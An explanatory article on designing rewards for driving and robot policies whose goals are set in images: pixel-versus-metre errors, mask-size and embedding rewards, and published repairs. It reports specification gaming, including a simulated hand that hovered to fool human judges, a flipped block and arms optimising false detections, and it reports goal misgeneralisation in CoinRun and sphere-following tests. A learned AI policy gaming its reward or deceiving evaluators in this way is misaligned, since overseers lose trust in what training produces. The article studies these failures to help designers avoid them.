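# Reward specification for driving policies whose goals are set in images

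## How a driving policy is trained towards a goal set in an image

Reward specification means turning what people want from a machine into a number that a training procedure can increase. A driving policy is a function, usually a neural network, that takes in what the vehicle senses and outputs steering, throttle and braking. Reinforcement learning trains the policy without showing it the right actions. The policy acts, a rule called the reward function returns a number, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that actions followed by high numbers become more likely. Designers have mostly based this rule on speed, lane position and collisions. Some now compute the reward from images, using where an object sits in the camera frame, how closely the view resembles a photograph, or how well the view matches a written sentence.

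### One car on one road

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes a small early experiment on a real car that illustrates the basic terms. A two-seat electric Renault Twizy learned to keep its lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road, with a safety driver on board. The state is everything about the car and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including the grip of the tyres and any tractor around the bend. The observation is the part of the state that reaches the policy, which here was the image from one forward-facing camera, the measured speed and the steering angle. From these the policy produced an action, which consisted of a steering angle and a target speed.

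Kendall and colleagues treated the observation as an adequate substitute for the state, which is reasonable on an empty lane but rarely in traffic. *PerlAD* (2026), a method for training policies that map sensor data directly to driving decisions, treats driving as partially observable. The policy receives images from cameras all around the car, but it never receives the full state, which includes the motion of other road users.

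*Found-RL* (Qu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) trained policies in the driving simulator CARLA on top-down images that left out many poles, fences and plants. The cars kept scraping these objects, which ended the drive, yet the last image before the end looked almost the same as the one before it. The team therefore let cars pass through the missing objects in all experiments. This made the training signal cleaner, but it left only the reward for keeping to the lane centre to discourage the policies from brushing the roadside.

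At every step the reward function paid the Twizy's policy its forward speed. An episode is one drive from start to finish, and here the finish came when the safety driver took over. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Forward speed summed over time is distance, so this rule pays for the distance covered before a human has to step in. Training usually discounts the sum, which means that it multiplies each later reward by a further factor γ between 0 and 1:

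G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Kendall and colleagues used a discount factor of γ = 0.9. At a steady 2 metres per second, the reward is 2 per step. If the drive goes on indefinitely, the return is 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. If the car swerves and the safety driver takes over after three steps, the return is 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42. The reward rule contains no separate penalty for leaving the lane, because losing the later rewards already lowers the return. Discounting also weights training towards near-term rewards, since a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value.

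A simulated car has no safety driver to end an episode, so designers write rules for when it ends. *VLM-RL* (2024), a method tested in CARLA, ends an episode when the car collides with anything, drifts more than 3 metres from the centre line, or stays below 1 km/h for more than 90 seconds.

The Twizy's task was tiny by present standards, and the team could undo an episode when another driver wanted to use the road. The policy that used a compressed form of the image drove the whole road without an intervention after 11 training episodes and 15 minutes. The version that used raw pixels took 35 episodes and 37 minutes and still needed one intervention. Driving straight at a constant speed needed 11 interventions, so the road required some steering.

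A policy trained this way has no access to the reward function itself. It receives only the rewards for the steps it takes, as Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) explain in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, their survey of how learning systems represent goals, so the rewards the function would have given in situations that never came up have no effect on the network. The designers also have to express everything they care about as one number. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) lists safety, comfort, efficiency and compliance as aims that are often compressed into a single reward, and says this biases training.

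### Goals in the picture and goals on the map

The Twizy's policy received camera images, but its reward came from the car's speed and the safety driver's interventions. The policy had no target in the images or on a map, and Kendall and colleagues list the missing navigation goal among the limits of their reward.

An image-space goal defines the target by something about an image rather than by a place on the road. Colas and colleagues define any goal in reinforcement learning as a compact representation of the target paired with a function that measures progress towards it. Either part can refer to the map or to the image. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025), both refer to the map. The reward function rewards the vehicle for the distance it advances along a reference route at each step, adds 10 on arrival, and subtracts 5 if the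 episode ends any other way. Giving a policy camera images does not make its goal an image-space goal. The mobile robot in *Robot Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance from Randomly Positioned External Cameras* (2026) receives camera images of the room, but its goal is still given as the direction and distance to a point, and it succeeds by coming within 0.2 metres of that point.

The simplest image-space goal is a point, a box, or a mask (the exact set of pixels that an object covers) marked in the camera frame. *Learning Approach to Efficient Vision-based Active Tracking of a Flying Target* (2025) rewards a chasing drone for keeping its target near the centre of the frame and at the desired distance. *DeTrack* (2026), also on drones, sums three reward terms. The first two are for the accuracy of the box around the target and whether the target is visible. The third is for collisions and is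 the only one that refers to anything outside the image.

A designer can instead supply an example picture or clip for the policy to match. In *120 Minutes and a Laptop* (2026), a mobile robot's observation and goal are both colour images, and the reward function takes the goal image as one of its inputs. The remaining option is to describe the goal in words and reward the policy for how well the camera view fits the description.

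Goals given as images or sentences need no map or position sensor, and almost anyone can take a photograph or write a sentence. In *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026), a drone policy had to reach the viewpoint of a photograph without a map or the goal's coordinates. It succeeded in 84% of 25 real flights in an indoor space that was new to it. However, *VLD* (2025) reports navigation runs that failed because the goal picture was ambiguous, and others where the robot came upon a view that looked like the goal while the real one was far away.

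### Similarity as a number

Progress towards a goal given as coordinates can be measured by the remaining distance. Goals given as example pictures or sentences need another measure, which is usually based on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network assigns to an image or a text, so that similar content gets similar lists. CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions, has one part that embeds images and another that embeds text. Its training pulled the embeddings of matching pictures and captions together and pushed those of mismatched ones apart, which makes it possible to compare a camera view with a sentence.

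Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point the same way. One multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both lists:

sim(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + u₃v₃ + …) / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

Real embeddings are long, but three numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. If the goal has the embedding (1, 2, 2), its length is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. A camera view with the embedding (2, 1, 2) also has length 3. The products of matching entries add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so the similarity is 8/(3 × 3), or about 0.89. For another view, (2, −2, 1), the products are 2, −4 and 2, so the similarity is 0. A reward equal to the similarity would therefore be about 0.89 for the first view and 0 for the second. Doubling every entry of the first view's embedding, to (4, 2, 4), doesn't change the similarity, because the measure ignores length. The lowest possible similarity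 is −1, for an embedding that points in exactly the opposite direction from the goal's, such as (−1, −2, −2).

Colas and colleagues describe two common ways to make a reward out of a distance between embeddings. The function can give a reward at every step that increases as the current view gets closer to the goal, or it can give 1 once the distance falls below a threshold and 0 until then. In both cases, no single number in an embedding stands for "lane" or "pedestrian". A high reward means that the network places the current view and the goal close together, and whether that closeness corresponds to good driving depends on what the network learned from its own training images.

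### Three images that are easy to confuse

In this field, "the image" can mean the picture the policy receives, the picture the reward function scores, or the picture a person uses to judge the result. These pictures often differ within one system.

In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave their policy a bird's-eye view, a top-down picture of the road and traffic around the car. The simulator drew it from perfect records of what was where, which no real car has. The policy also received the car's speed and controls and the next 15 points of its route. The reward came partly from a bird's-eye picture and partly from a front camera, whose frames went to an object detector and, when the detector found something like a pedestrian or a cyclist, to a large model that describes scenes in words. The policy did not receive the front-camera frames, so a frame could lower the reward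 for something the policy could not detect, unless the same thing also appeared in the top-down view. After training, the policy drove without the reward system.

Other systems also give the vision–language model and the policy different inputs. For each step, *VLM-RL* stores the raw image for CLIP to score and the processed input from which the policy learns. In Qu and colleagues' system, the vision–language models that suggest actions to the policy receive a colour image 192 pixels square, while the policy receives a stack of 15 masks, each 96 pixels wide.

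The Twizy's safety driver could look at the road itself, but many human judges have less information. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot hand whose task was to grasp an object and whose reward came from a model of human judgements. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which fooled the human evaluator because it looked like grasping from that angle.

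### Two routes to an unintended strategy

An unintended strategy is learned behavior that scores well in training without doing the task the designer intended. The robot hand learned one through a loophole in its reward, which it could earn by hovering. Krakovna and colleagues give a simpler case, in which a simulated arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one but was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead. Reward shaping, which adds reward terms that hint at how to succeed, can also open loopholes.

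Kendall and colleagues noted a possible loophole in their own reward. A policy rewarded for distance driven without intervention might avoid hard manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain, which cross oncoming traffic. Their lane-following runs did not test this. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites a formal criterion for rewards of this sort, under which a stand-in reward is hackable if it ranks one policy strictly above another that is strictly better by the true reward. The criterion establishes that a loophole exists but does not measure how much harm follows if training finds it.

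A policy can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is given for the intended goal, but the policy learns another goal that would have earned about as much reward in the situations that came up during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on the pixels of CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward was 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it elsewhere, the policy still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

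Another of their tests is closer to the problem of goals in images. A policy trained to reach a yellow line was then tested with a red line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward had fitted "yellow" and "line" equally well, so it didn't specify which mattered. Training a car to pull up at a red delivery van could leave the same ambiguity between "red" and "delivery van".

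Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by two conditions: the policy earns a low reward in the new situation, and its path is more probable if it is pursuing some goal than if it is a device optimised for nothing. The second condition excludes plain incompetence, such as skidding off a wet road. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy that trained alongside an expert which visited coloured spheres in the correct order. The policy learned to follow the expert. When the researchers swapped in a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the policy followed that one too, even though it could observe the negative rewards it was collecting.

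Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, work out how rare revealing situations must be for training to accept a policy that pursues the wrong goal. If the return is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and α is the share of training situations in which pursuing the rival goal lowers the return under the intended goal, then a policy that pursues the rival goal everywhere falls short of the best possible return by at most α. In practice, training also falls short of the best return, by a margin ε. If α is no larger than ε, the wrong policy counts as a successful outcome of training. For example, if one situation in a hundred is revealing and training gets within 0.02 of the best return, the wrong policy is not ruled out. The theorem shows that training can produce such a policy, but experiments are needed to find out how often it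 does.

Scoring the unwanted drive with the training reward distinguishes the two failures, because a loophole scores high while a misgeneralised goal scores low once the learned and intended goals diverge. A loophole calls for a different reward function, and a misgeneralised goal for different training situations. The two failures may be harder to distinguish when rewards are computed from images. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward stays reliable in the rare situations that separate the goals, but concede that in practice it may be wrong in exactly those situations. If a reward network misjudges an unusual street scene, training on more such scenes only reinforces the mistake.

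## Targets marked in the camera image

When a target is marked in the camera image, the reward function measures error in pixels, but safety depends on the error in metres. The number of metres a pixel represents depends on how far away the target is.

### From pixels to metres

Suppose a camera sits at height H above a flat road and points straight ahead, so that the horizon crosses the middle of the picture. A point on the road at distance D lies H below the camera, and the line of sight to it slopes down by H/D. The focal length f, expressed in pixels, converts slopes into positions in the picture, so the point appears

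y = f × H / D

pixels below the horizon. *Road Curb Detection and Localization with Monocular Forward-view Vehicle Camera* (2020) derives this relation for a camera looking out of a car, and inverts it to D = f × H / y to obtain distances from a single picture.

With a focal length f of 1,000 pixels and a camera height H of 1.5 metres, f × H is 1,500, so road points 10, 50 and 100 metres ahead lie 150, 30 and 15 pixels below the horizon. The stretch from 50 to 100 metres takes up only 15 rows of the image.

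Suppose the marker is 15 pixels too high. For a target 10 metres away, it sits 135 pixels below the horizon instead of 150, which corresponds to 1,500 / 135 ≈ 11.1 metres, an error of about 1.1 metres. For a target 50 metres away, it sits 15 pixels below the horizon instead of 30, which corresponds to 100 metres, an error of 50 metres. For a target 100 metres away, it sits on the horizon and matches no point on the road.

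For small slips, the error in metres is roughly D² / (f × H) times the error in pixels. An error of one pixel corresponds to about 7 centimetres at 10 metres, 1.7 metres at 50 and 6.7 metres at 100. *Vision-based Vehicle Speed Estimation* (2021), a survey, notes that the uncertainty grows with the square of distance even when the camera is perfectly calibrated. *Analytical Modeling and Correction of Distance Error in Homography-Based Ground-Plane Mapping* (2026) derives the same growth for a slightly misplaced horizon. When a car brakes, its nose dips and the horizon shifts in the image. With the camera above, one degree of pitch moves the horizon by about 17 pixels, which is more than the slip in the example.

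A reward function that subtracted one point per pixel of error would subtract 15 points for a 1.1-metre miss and the same for a 50-metre miss. The policy would then gain as much reward from correcting the small mistake as the large one. Marking the target afresh in every frame reduces the problem, because an error of a given number of metres covers more pixels as the car gets closer. At speed, however, this delays the correction, which may then require hard braking.

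### The width of the car ahead

The same geometry applies to the box around a lead car. A car of width W at distance Z appears f × W / Z pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1000, the box around a car 1.8 metres wide measures 180 pixels across at 10 metres, 36 at 50 and 18 at 100. If the box is drawn 15 pixels too narrow, the estimated distance rises from 10 metres to 10.9, and from 50 metres to 86.

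Errors in the focal length are milder at long range, because they change every distance by the same proportion. In *Auto-calibration Method Using Stop Signs for Urban Autonomous Driving Applications* (2020), a 5% error means an object estimated at 50 metres is actually between 47.6 and 52.6 metres away.

The width of a box also depends on the width of the vehicle, not only its distance. A reward for keeping the vehicle ahead 36 pixels wide produces a gap of 50 metres behind the 1.8-metre car, 69 metres behind a lorry 2.5 metres wide, and 22 metres behind a motorcycle 0.8 metres wide. At 108 km/h, a car covers 22 metres in less than three quarters of a second, so a policy that followed this reward exactly would tailgate the motorcyclist.

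Engineers have nonetheless built useful driving aids on these measurements. *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, by Stein, Mano and Shashua, describes a cruise control that uses one camera to keep its distance, and works out how the imaging geometry limits its accuracy. *Forward collision warning with a single camera*, by Dagan, Mano and colleagues, computes the time to contact directly from the size and position of vehicles in the image. The width of a box divided by the rate at which it grows equals the distance divided by the closing speed, so the calculation needs neither the focal length nor the vehicle's true width. If a box 36 pixels wide grows by 7.2 pixels per second, contact is five seconds away.

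A reward could therefore use time to contact to penalise closing in too fast, without measuring any distance in metres. But time to contact cannot set a following distance, because when two cars travel at the same speed, the box stops growing and the time to contact is infinite, whether the gap is 5 metres or 50.

### Following a car and losing sight of it

Visual servoing is the older engineering name for moving a camera until its picture matches a desired one. Lee, Levine and Abbeel (2017), in *Learning Visual Servoing with Deep Features and Fitted Q-Iteration*, applied reinforcement learning to it in a simulator, where a small drone followed a car through city streets. They used a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed, so training made it small:

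cost = √[ (x/z)² + (y/z)² + (1/z − 1/z*)² ]

Here x and y are the car's sideways and vertical offsets from the camera's line of sight, z is its distance along that line, and z* is the desired distance. The ratios x/z and y/z give the car's position in the image. The last term compares inverse distances. Apparent size is proportional to 1/z, so this term in effect measures the error in how large the car looks.

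The cost is therefore as insensitive to distance as the pixels are. If the desired distance is 15 metres, a drone that stays 20 metres from the car but keeps it centred incurs a penalty of 1/15 − 1/20, or about 0.017 per step. A drone at the right distance incurs the same penalty for being 25 centimetres off to one side. The distance term never exceeds 1/15, or 0.067, however far the drone falls behind, but it reaches 0.133 when the drone comes within 5 metres. This bias may be sensible for a drone above a street, but a car that had to keep up with a convoy would need a steeper penalty for lagging.

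An episode ended early if the car left the picture or the drone came within 4 metres of it. Every step of following adds a cost, so without a further rule a policy could keep its total low by losing the car at once. Lee and colleagues prevented this by multiplying the last cost before the loss by the number of steps remaining. If the drone loses the car at step 20 of 100 with a cost of 0.15, the final cost is 81 × 0.15, or about 12. Training discounted later costs by a factor of 0.9 per step, but this cost is added all at once, so losing the car never gives a lower total than keeping it in view with the same error until the end.

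The penalty for losing sight of the car depends on how well the car was framed just before. A policy that could quickly turn the camera away from a perfectly framed car would therefore receive almost no penalty. The simulator prevented this by limiting the drone's turns to 9 degrees per step, so the car normally drifts towards the edge of the image first, and the penalty rises as it does. A fixed penalty would work better for a system with a faster camera mount.

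In tests on 100 drives, Lee and colleagues added up the cost over as many as 100 steps. Their best policy compared views using features from a network trained to classify photographs. After only 20 training drives, it averaged 1.11 on cars used in training and 0.90 on new ones. Policies that compared raw pixel colours averaged about 8, and did badly when a lamp post or crosswalk markings were in the picture with the car. A separate policy that received the car's true position averaged 0.59.

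The choice of tracker mattered too. A classical controller that steered by the corners of a box around the car averaged 0.86 with the simulator's exact box and 1.70 with the box from a leading tracker of the time.

None of these visual mistakes affected the cost, because Lee and colleagues calculated the error in the image from the car's true position in the simulator, without using the image itself. A lamp post therefore could not be mistaken for the car. But the rule for whether the car was in view checked only whether its position fell within the camera's field of view and ignored anything in between, so the drone could receive a low cost even when a building hid the car.

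### Rewards for the size of a mask

On a real vehicle nobody supplies the target's true position for free, which makes it attractive to compute the reward from the picture itself. Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, did so mainly for robot arms with a camera near the gripper. An object detector or colour filter marks the target's pixels in each frame. If R′ is the share of the picture they cover, the reward is

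R = 2 / (1 + e^(−10R′)) − 1

The curve boosts the reward for small masks. A target covering 1% of the picture earns 0.05, one covering 10% earns 0.46, and one covering half earns 0.99. The function also subtracts 1 at every step and adds a bonus on arrival, so a policy never earns more by lingering near the target with a large mask than by finishing. If the function rewarded growth of the mask instead, a policy could earn reward repeatedly by approaching the target and retreating.

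In simulation, this reward trained the arms to reach objects about as fast as a reward based on true distance, and more stably. For picking objects up, Shahriar and colleagues gave the mask reward only when the target appeared in the part of the image between the gripper's fingers. Nine of eleven training runs succeeded in more than 90% of attempts, compared with two of eleven for policies that received the target's position and a distance reward. In the failed runs, the gripper hovered near the object without grasping it, because rewarding distance alone gave the policy no incentive to line up the fingers. The policies differed in their input as well as their reward, so the reward may not account for all of the difference in success.

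This design suits roads less well than tabletops. A mask's area shrinks with the square of distance. If a car's rear measures 1.8 by 1.5 metres and the picture 1,280 by 720 pixels, the formula above gives 0.0015 at 100 metres, 0.006 at 50 and 0.15 at 10. A vehicle closing from 100 metres to 50 would gain almost nothing per step, and nearly all the reward would come in the last few metres. An arm reaching for an apple is meant to end at the target, but a car following another needs to keep the mask at a desired size rather than make it as large as possible, so it faces the motorcycle problem.

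Once the target leaves the picture, the mask reward is zero whichever way the vehicle turns, so it doesn't help the policy find the target again. Shahriar and colleagues tested a related difficulty with a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach coloured stickers on the walls of an arena. They based the reward on true distance and used the masks only as input to the policy. Policies given masks had to learn to rotate until the sticker came into view, and their final performance was slightly worse than that of policies given the sticker's position.

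False detections were a more serious weakness on the real arms. Shahriar and colleagues trained one arm from scratch on four objects, using masks from one of two ready-made detectors. With Detic, the arm learned to reach the objects within 60,000 steps. With Grounding DINO, false detections were so common that the policy optimized for the reward from false masks and failed to reach the targets. That run took 100,000 steps over 1,000 episodes, and each episode was capped at 100 steps, so practically all of them ran out of time.

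Grounding DINO had worked well when it supplied only the policy's input. A second arm, whose policy had trained in simulation with exact masks, used the detector's masks in the real world and reached familiar objects in 96% of 25 trials. The arms, cameras and objects differed, so the comparison is not clean. But the result is consistent with the explanation that a detector used only for input causes occasional errors, while training on its score teaches the policy to repeat whatever produces those errors.

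### Turning the camera instead of approaching

A policy can earn a reward for keeping the target in the middle of the image while staying in place. A drone can turn on the spot, and a robot with a swivelling camera can turn only the camera. Lee and colleagues' inverse-distance term limits this, since turning does not change the distance to the car.

A reward term for mask size is an imperfect safeguard, because the mask can grow without the vehicle getting closer to the target. An ordinary camera stretches objects towards the edges of the picture, so a small object 45 degrees off centre covers about 2.8 times the area it would cover in the middle at the same distance. With a wide enough lens, a policy rewarded only for mask size could gain as much by turning 45 degrees away from the target as by driving 40% of the way to it. Adding a term for the target's position in the frame removes most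 of this gain.

Lorimer, Saunders and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning of Dolly-In Filming Using a Ground-Based Robot*, combined the two terms. A dolly-in is a film shot in which the camera rolls smoothly towards its subject, here a green ball. The reward function compared the ball's share of the picture and its position with desired values. Their full robot could drive, steer, pan and tilt, so it could have kept the ball centred by panning while its wheels pointed elsewhere. The reward function therefore included a penalty on the angle between the robot's heading and the ball:

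heading error = angle of the ball from the picture's centre + pan angle of the camera

If the camera has panned 40 degrees to the left and the ball is in the middle of the picture, the position term adds no penalty, but the heading error is 40 degrees. The picture gives the ball's angle relative to the camera, and a sensor in the camera mount gives the pan angle, so the penalty can be computed without depth or a map.

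In simulation, the trained policy did about as well as a hand-tuned controller. On the real robot, over 30 runs from three starting positions, the ball's final share of the image averaged between 9.6% and 11.1%, depending on the starting position, against about 10.1% in simulation. Lorimer and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the heading penalty, so the results do not show how often the robot would have panned instead of steering without it. A car with a fixed forward camera cannot pan, but it can still turn towards a target across a lane boundary. Such a heading penalty would make that worse, because it penalises pointing away from the target even where the road leads away from it.

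### Putting the pixel back on the ground

The most direct way to fix the mismatch between pixels and metres is to convert the pixel into a physical location before scoring it. *Grounding VLN* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot that follows written directions through buildings. The system, GroundingVLN, uses a vision–language model to choose a pixel on the floor as the next destination. It then uses depth measurements to convert the pixel into a point in space, and a conventional planner finds a path there.

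During reinforcement learning, a reward map covers the whole picture. For each pixel, the training code works out where the robot would end up and assigns a quality between 0 and 1. For destinations at least 2 metres away, it is

Q = 0.25 exp(−a² / 0.5) + 0.35 exp(−b² / 1.125) + 0.40 exp(−e² / 2)

where a is the sideways distance from the reference route, b the difference in progress along that route, and e the straight-line distance from the reference destination, all in metres. The reward term for the target is then 2Q − 1. The exact destination earns 1. A point on the route but one metre too far has a quality of 0.64 and earns 0.27.

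A pixel on a wall, furniture or any other surface the robot cannot cross has a quality of zero. When the correct decision was to move, choosing such a pixel makes the total reward −0.5 or lower, even if everything else in the output is right. A reward based only on pixel distance would have given a nearly perfect score to a wall pixel right beside the correct spot on the floor. The road equivalent would be a pixel on the kerb beside the lane.

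Li and colleagues tested both versions in simulated copies of real buildings, where success meant stopping within 3 metres of the destination. The system succeeded in 57.2% of runs without reinforcement learning, 66.2% with a reward for plain pixel distance, and 69.9% with the reward map. Plain pixel distance was therefore enough to achieve nine of the 12.7 percentage points gained with the reward map. But rooms are small, so pixel errors there translate into modest errors in metres. Converting pixels to metres should matter more on a road with targets 50 or 100 metres away, although it isn't possible to tell from this experiment by how much.

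The conversion needs accurate depth measurements. When Li and colleagues added simulated noise from a common stereo depth camera to the finished system's input, its success rate fell from 69.9% to 65.5%. The noise grew with the square of distance, from about 0.6 centimetres at 1 metre to 14 centimetres near 5 metres, the limit of the test. If it kept growing this way, the error would be about 14 metres at a distance of 50 metres. Converting pixels into places on a road would therefore require a different sensor, such as a laser scanner, or a map and the vehicle's accurate position on it.

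### Comparing pixels only near the goal

The opposite approach measures progress in metres and uses pixels only for the final alignment. *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* used it to train a drone policy that flies to the viewpoint of a photograph. The main reward used the drone's true position in the simulator, and gave 4 points for each metre it moved toward the goal and subtracted 20 for each metre it moved away. In the last stage of training, the team added a reprojection penalty. The simulator took points visible in the goal photograph, computed where they would appear in the drone's current view, and measured how far they had shifted.

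If o is the share of points that still fall inside the picture and p their average shift in pixels, the alignment score is

A = o × exp(−(p/5)²)

and the penalty per step, at a distance d of less than half a metre from the goal, is

0.02 × (1 − d²/0.25)² × (1 − A)

The penalty is about 0.0075 at 25 centimetres from the goal, with 90% of the points in view and an average shift of 5 pixels. It falls to zero at half a metre.

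The distance limit prevents the drone from earning reward in a corridor that looks identical to the one in the photograph but is somewhere else. The limit also helps with hidden targets. The formula does not check whether something blocks the view, but the training flights all had at least 0.6 metres of clearance around the goal, so no obstacle could stand between the goal viewpoint and a drone within the half-metre zone. A car parking beside a pillar would not have this guaranteed clearance.

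The penalty applies only near the goal, so a policy could in principle avoid it by stopping just outside that area, but the other reward terms make this a poor strategy. Driving the last half metre earns 2 points for progress, enough to offset 100 steps of the maximum penalty, and arriving successfully earns another 10.

Success in simulation rose from 64.8% before the last stage to 82.3% after it. The penalty's contribution is unknown because that stage also introduced reinforcement learning for the camera-based policy and turned collisions back on, and the team did not test the penalty separately.

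The same work includes a more informative test of pixel matching as a goal in itself. The team flew a classical visual-servoing controller that received perfect matches between the current and goal images, along with exact depth and motion data. At its slowest setting, it reached the goal in 74.6% of 1,000 simulated flights and crashed in 252. At its fastest setting, it crashed in 333. It hit obstacles despite the perfect matches because the image error it followed contained no information about them. When the controller had to find the matches with a standard image-matching method, success fell to 40.8%. Most of the failures were then timeouts, and in nearly all of these the drone was hovering almost motionless, typically 5 metres from the goal.

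### Hidden targets and impostors

A single image cannot distinguish a small object nearby from a large one far away along the same line of sight. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how this kind of ambiguity misled people judging a simulated robot hand, which appeared to grasp an object but was only hovering between it and the camera. The judges watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one closer to the goal. Researchers then fitted a reward function to these choices and trained the policy on it. The judges could not tell that the gripper was in front of the object instead of around it, so their honest answers produced a reward function that rewarded the appearance of grasping.

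OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the judges to estimate by eye. It did not change the training method. People who rate driving from front-camera clips would have similar trouble judging distance. With the camera used above, a lead car is 36 pixels wide at 50 metres and 30 pixels wide at 60 metres, and few viewers would notice the difference without a scale in the picture.

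A detector that draws masks has the same weakness and adds errors of its own, as the false detections on the robot arm showed. The reward can also mislead when the detector is right, if the target is temporarily hidden. If a van pulls in between a car and the vehicle it is following, the mask vanishes and the reward drops, although the policy has done nothing wrong. A policy could avoid these drops by driving so close to the lead car that nobody can pull in, so the reward would favour tailgating.

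To keep track of landmarks that left the camera's view, Li and colleagues stored each one as a point in three dimensions when they prepared GroundingVLN's training examples. A tracking model followed the landmark through the video, and the system accepted a new sighting only if it lay within 2 metres of the stored point. A chair could then disappear behind a door frame and keep its identity when it came back, without being confused with a similar chair across the room. Without this step, success fell from 69.9% to 62.2%, a larger drop than scoring by plain pixel distance caused. For a moving car, the system would also need to predict the car's path, since after a few seconds out of sight it may be far from its last known position.

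Li and colleagues were less strict in the reward itself. They gave a small bonus for pointing at the right landmarks, but any visible object with the right label counted, so with two doors in view, pointing at either one earned the bonus. They allowed this because the coordinates in their training examples were occasionally wrong. The same tolerance would be a problem for a car told to stop behind a particular white van, because pointing at a different van could also earn the bonus. A designer can check whether a trained policy confuses similar objects by placing decoys in its view.

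### The data behind the repairs

The repairs differ in what they need besides a camera, and some of them need it only during training.

| Repair | Extra data during training | Extra data in use |
|---|---|---|
| Distance term and charge for losing the target (Lee and colleagues) | True position of the target | None |
| Mask-size reward (Shahriar and colleagues) | Object masks, and a distance to decide when the target is reached | Object masks |
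| Heading penalty (Lorimer and colleagues) | Pan angle of the camera | Pan angle of the camera |
| Reward map on the ground (Li and colleagues) | Depth, camera position and a reference route | Depth and camera position |
| Reprojection penalty (the image-goal drone) | Depth in the goal picture and both camera positions | None |
| Depth cues for human judges (OpenAI) | Reference lines in the video | None |

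The heading penalty and the depth cues are easy to add, but each closes only one loophole. The fixes for distance, obstacles or look-alikes need depth or position data during training. A simulator provides this data automatically, so the drone policies could train on exact geometry and then fly by camera. On real roads, a development car with laser scanners and precise positioning could collect the data needed to train policies for production cars that have only cameras. A team with only camera footage must accept rewards that barely reflect distant errors and are affected by the detector's mistakes.

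The remaining convenience is therefore mostly for the user of the finished system, who can point at a parking space on a screen without knowing its coordinates. The designer still needs coordinates to train a policy that handles the request safely. With true positions available, the designer could base the reward on distance alone, so there needs to be a reason to include the image in the reward function. The best reason comes from the pick-up experiment, where the image specified how the fingers should line up with the object, which the distance reward had left out.

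## Goals given as example pictures and footage

An example picture specifies the whole view rather than where one object should appear, as a mark in the camera image does, so the designer does not have to choose an object and a size. The reward function must then measure how far the current view is from the example.

### Comparing pixels

The most direct reward function compares the current view with the goal picture pixel by pixel. It subtracts each pixel's brightness in the goal picture from its brightness in the current view, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root.

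Florensa, Degrave and colleagues (2019), in *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control*, tracked the pixel distance to a goal picture during a successful run in a simulator. The policy had to push a ball around a wall until the 64-by-64-pixel top-down view matched the picture. The ball reached the right position after four seconds. Until then, the distance stayed at the same noisy level, so a reward based on it would not have shown the policy that it was making progress. Even after the ball arrived, the distance never reached zero, because the two pictures never matched exactly.

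The line is flat because the squared distance is the same whether the gap between the ball and its goal position is one ball's width or five. Suppose the ball covers 50 of the 4,096 pixels and differs from the floor by 0.8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If the ball does not overlap its goal position, the pictures differ at the 50 pixels where the ball is and the 50 where it should be, so the squared distance is 2 × 50 × 0.8² = 64. If the ball is exactly in place but a modest change in the light makes every pixel brighter by 0.125, the squared distance is 4,096 × 0.125² = 64, the same as when the ball is completely out of place.

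A camera mounted on a car adds another difficulty, because the whole view shifts when the car moves. If the car is even half a metre from where the goal photograph was taken, edges land on different pixels. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong et al., 2018) rejects pixel distance for this kind of reason, since similar arrangements of the world can look extremely different in pixels.

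### Comparing embeddings

Nair and colleagues measured the distance between embeddings instead. A robot first moved at random and collected pictures. The team used these to train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the picture from the list. With z as the embedding of the current view and z* as that of the goal picture, the reward is

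r = −‖z − z*‖

If the current view has the embedding (1, 2) and the goal has (4, 6), the distance is √(9 + 16) = 5 and the reward is −5. Besides learning to reconstruct images, a variational autoencoder keeps the embeddings close to a standard normal distribution. With an ordinary autoencoder, which lacks this constraint, the same reward often failed to produce meaningful behaviour.

Nair and colleagues had to keep retraining the network as the policy improved, because the policy reached places that the random movements had not, and the embeddings of those places could be arbitrary. This kind of reward is therefore least reliable where the policy does something new.

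Training a network to reconstruct pictures also favours whatever covers the most area. A pedestrian 50 metres away may cover a few dozen pixels, so leaving the pedestrian out adds very little to the reconstruction error. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2024) met the same problem with *Vista*, a model trained to predict driving video. Distant, monotonous regions dominate most driving footage, while moving vehicles take up little of it, so the team gave extra weight to the parts of the picture where the predicted motion was wrong.

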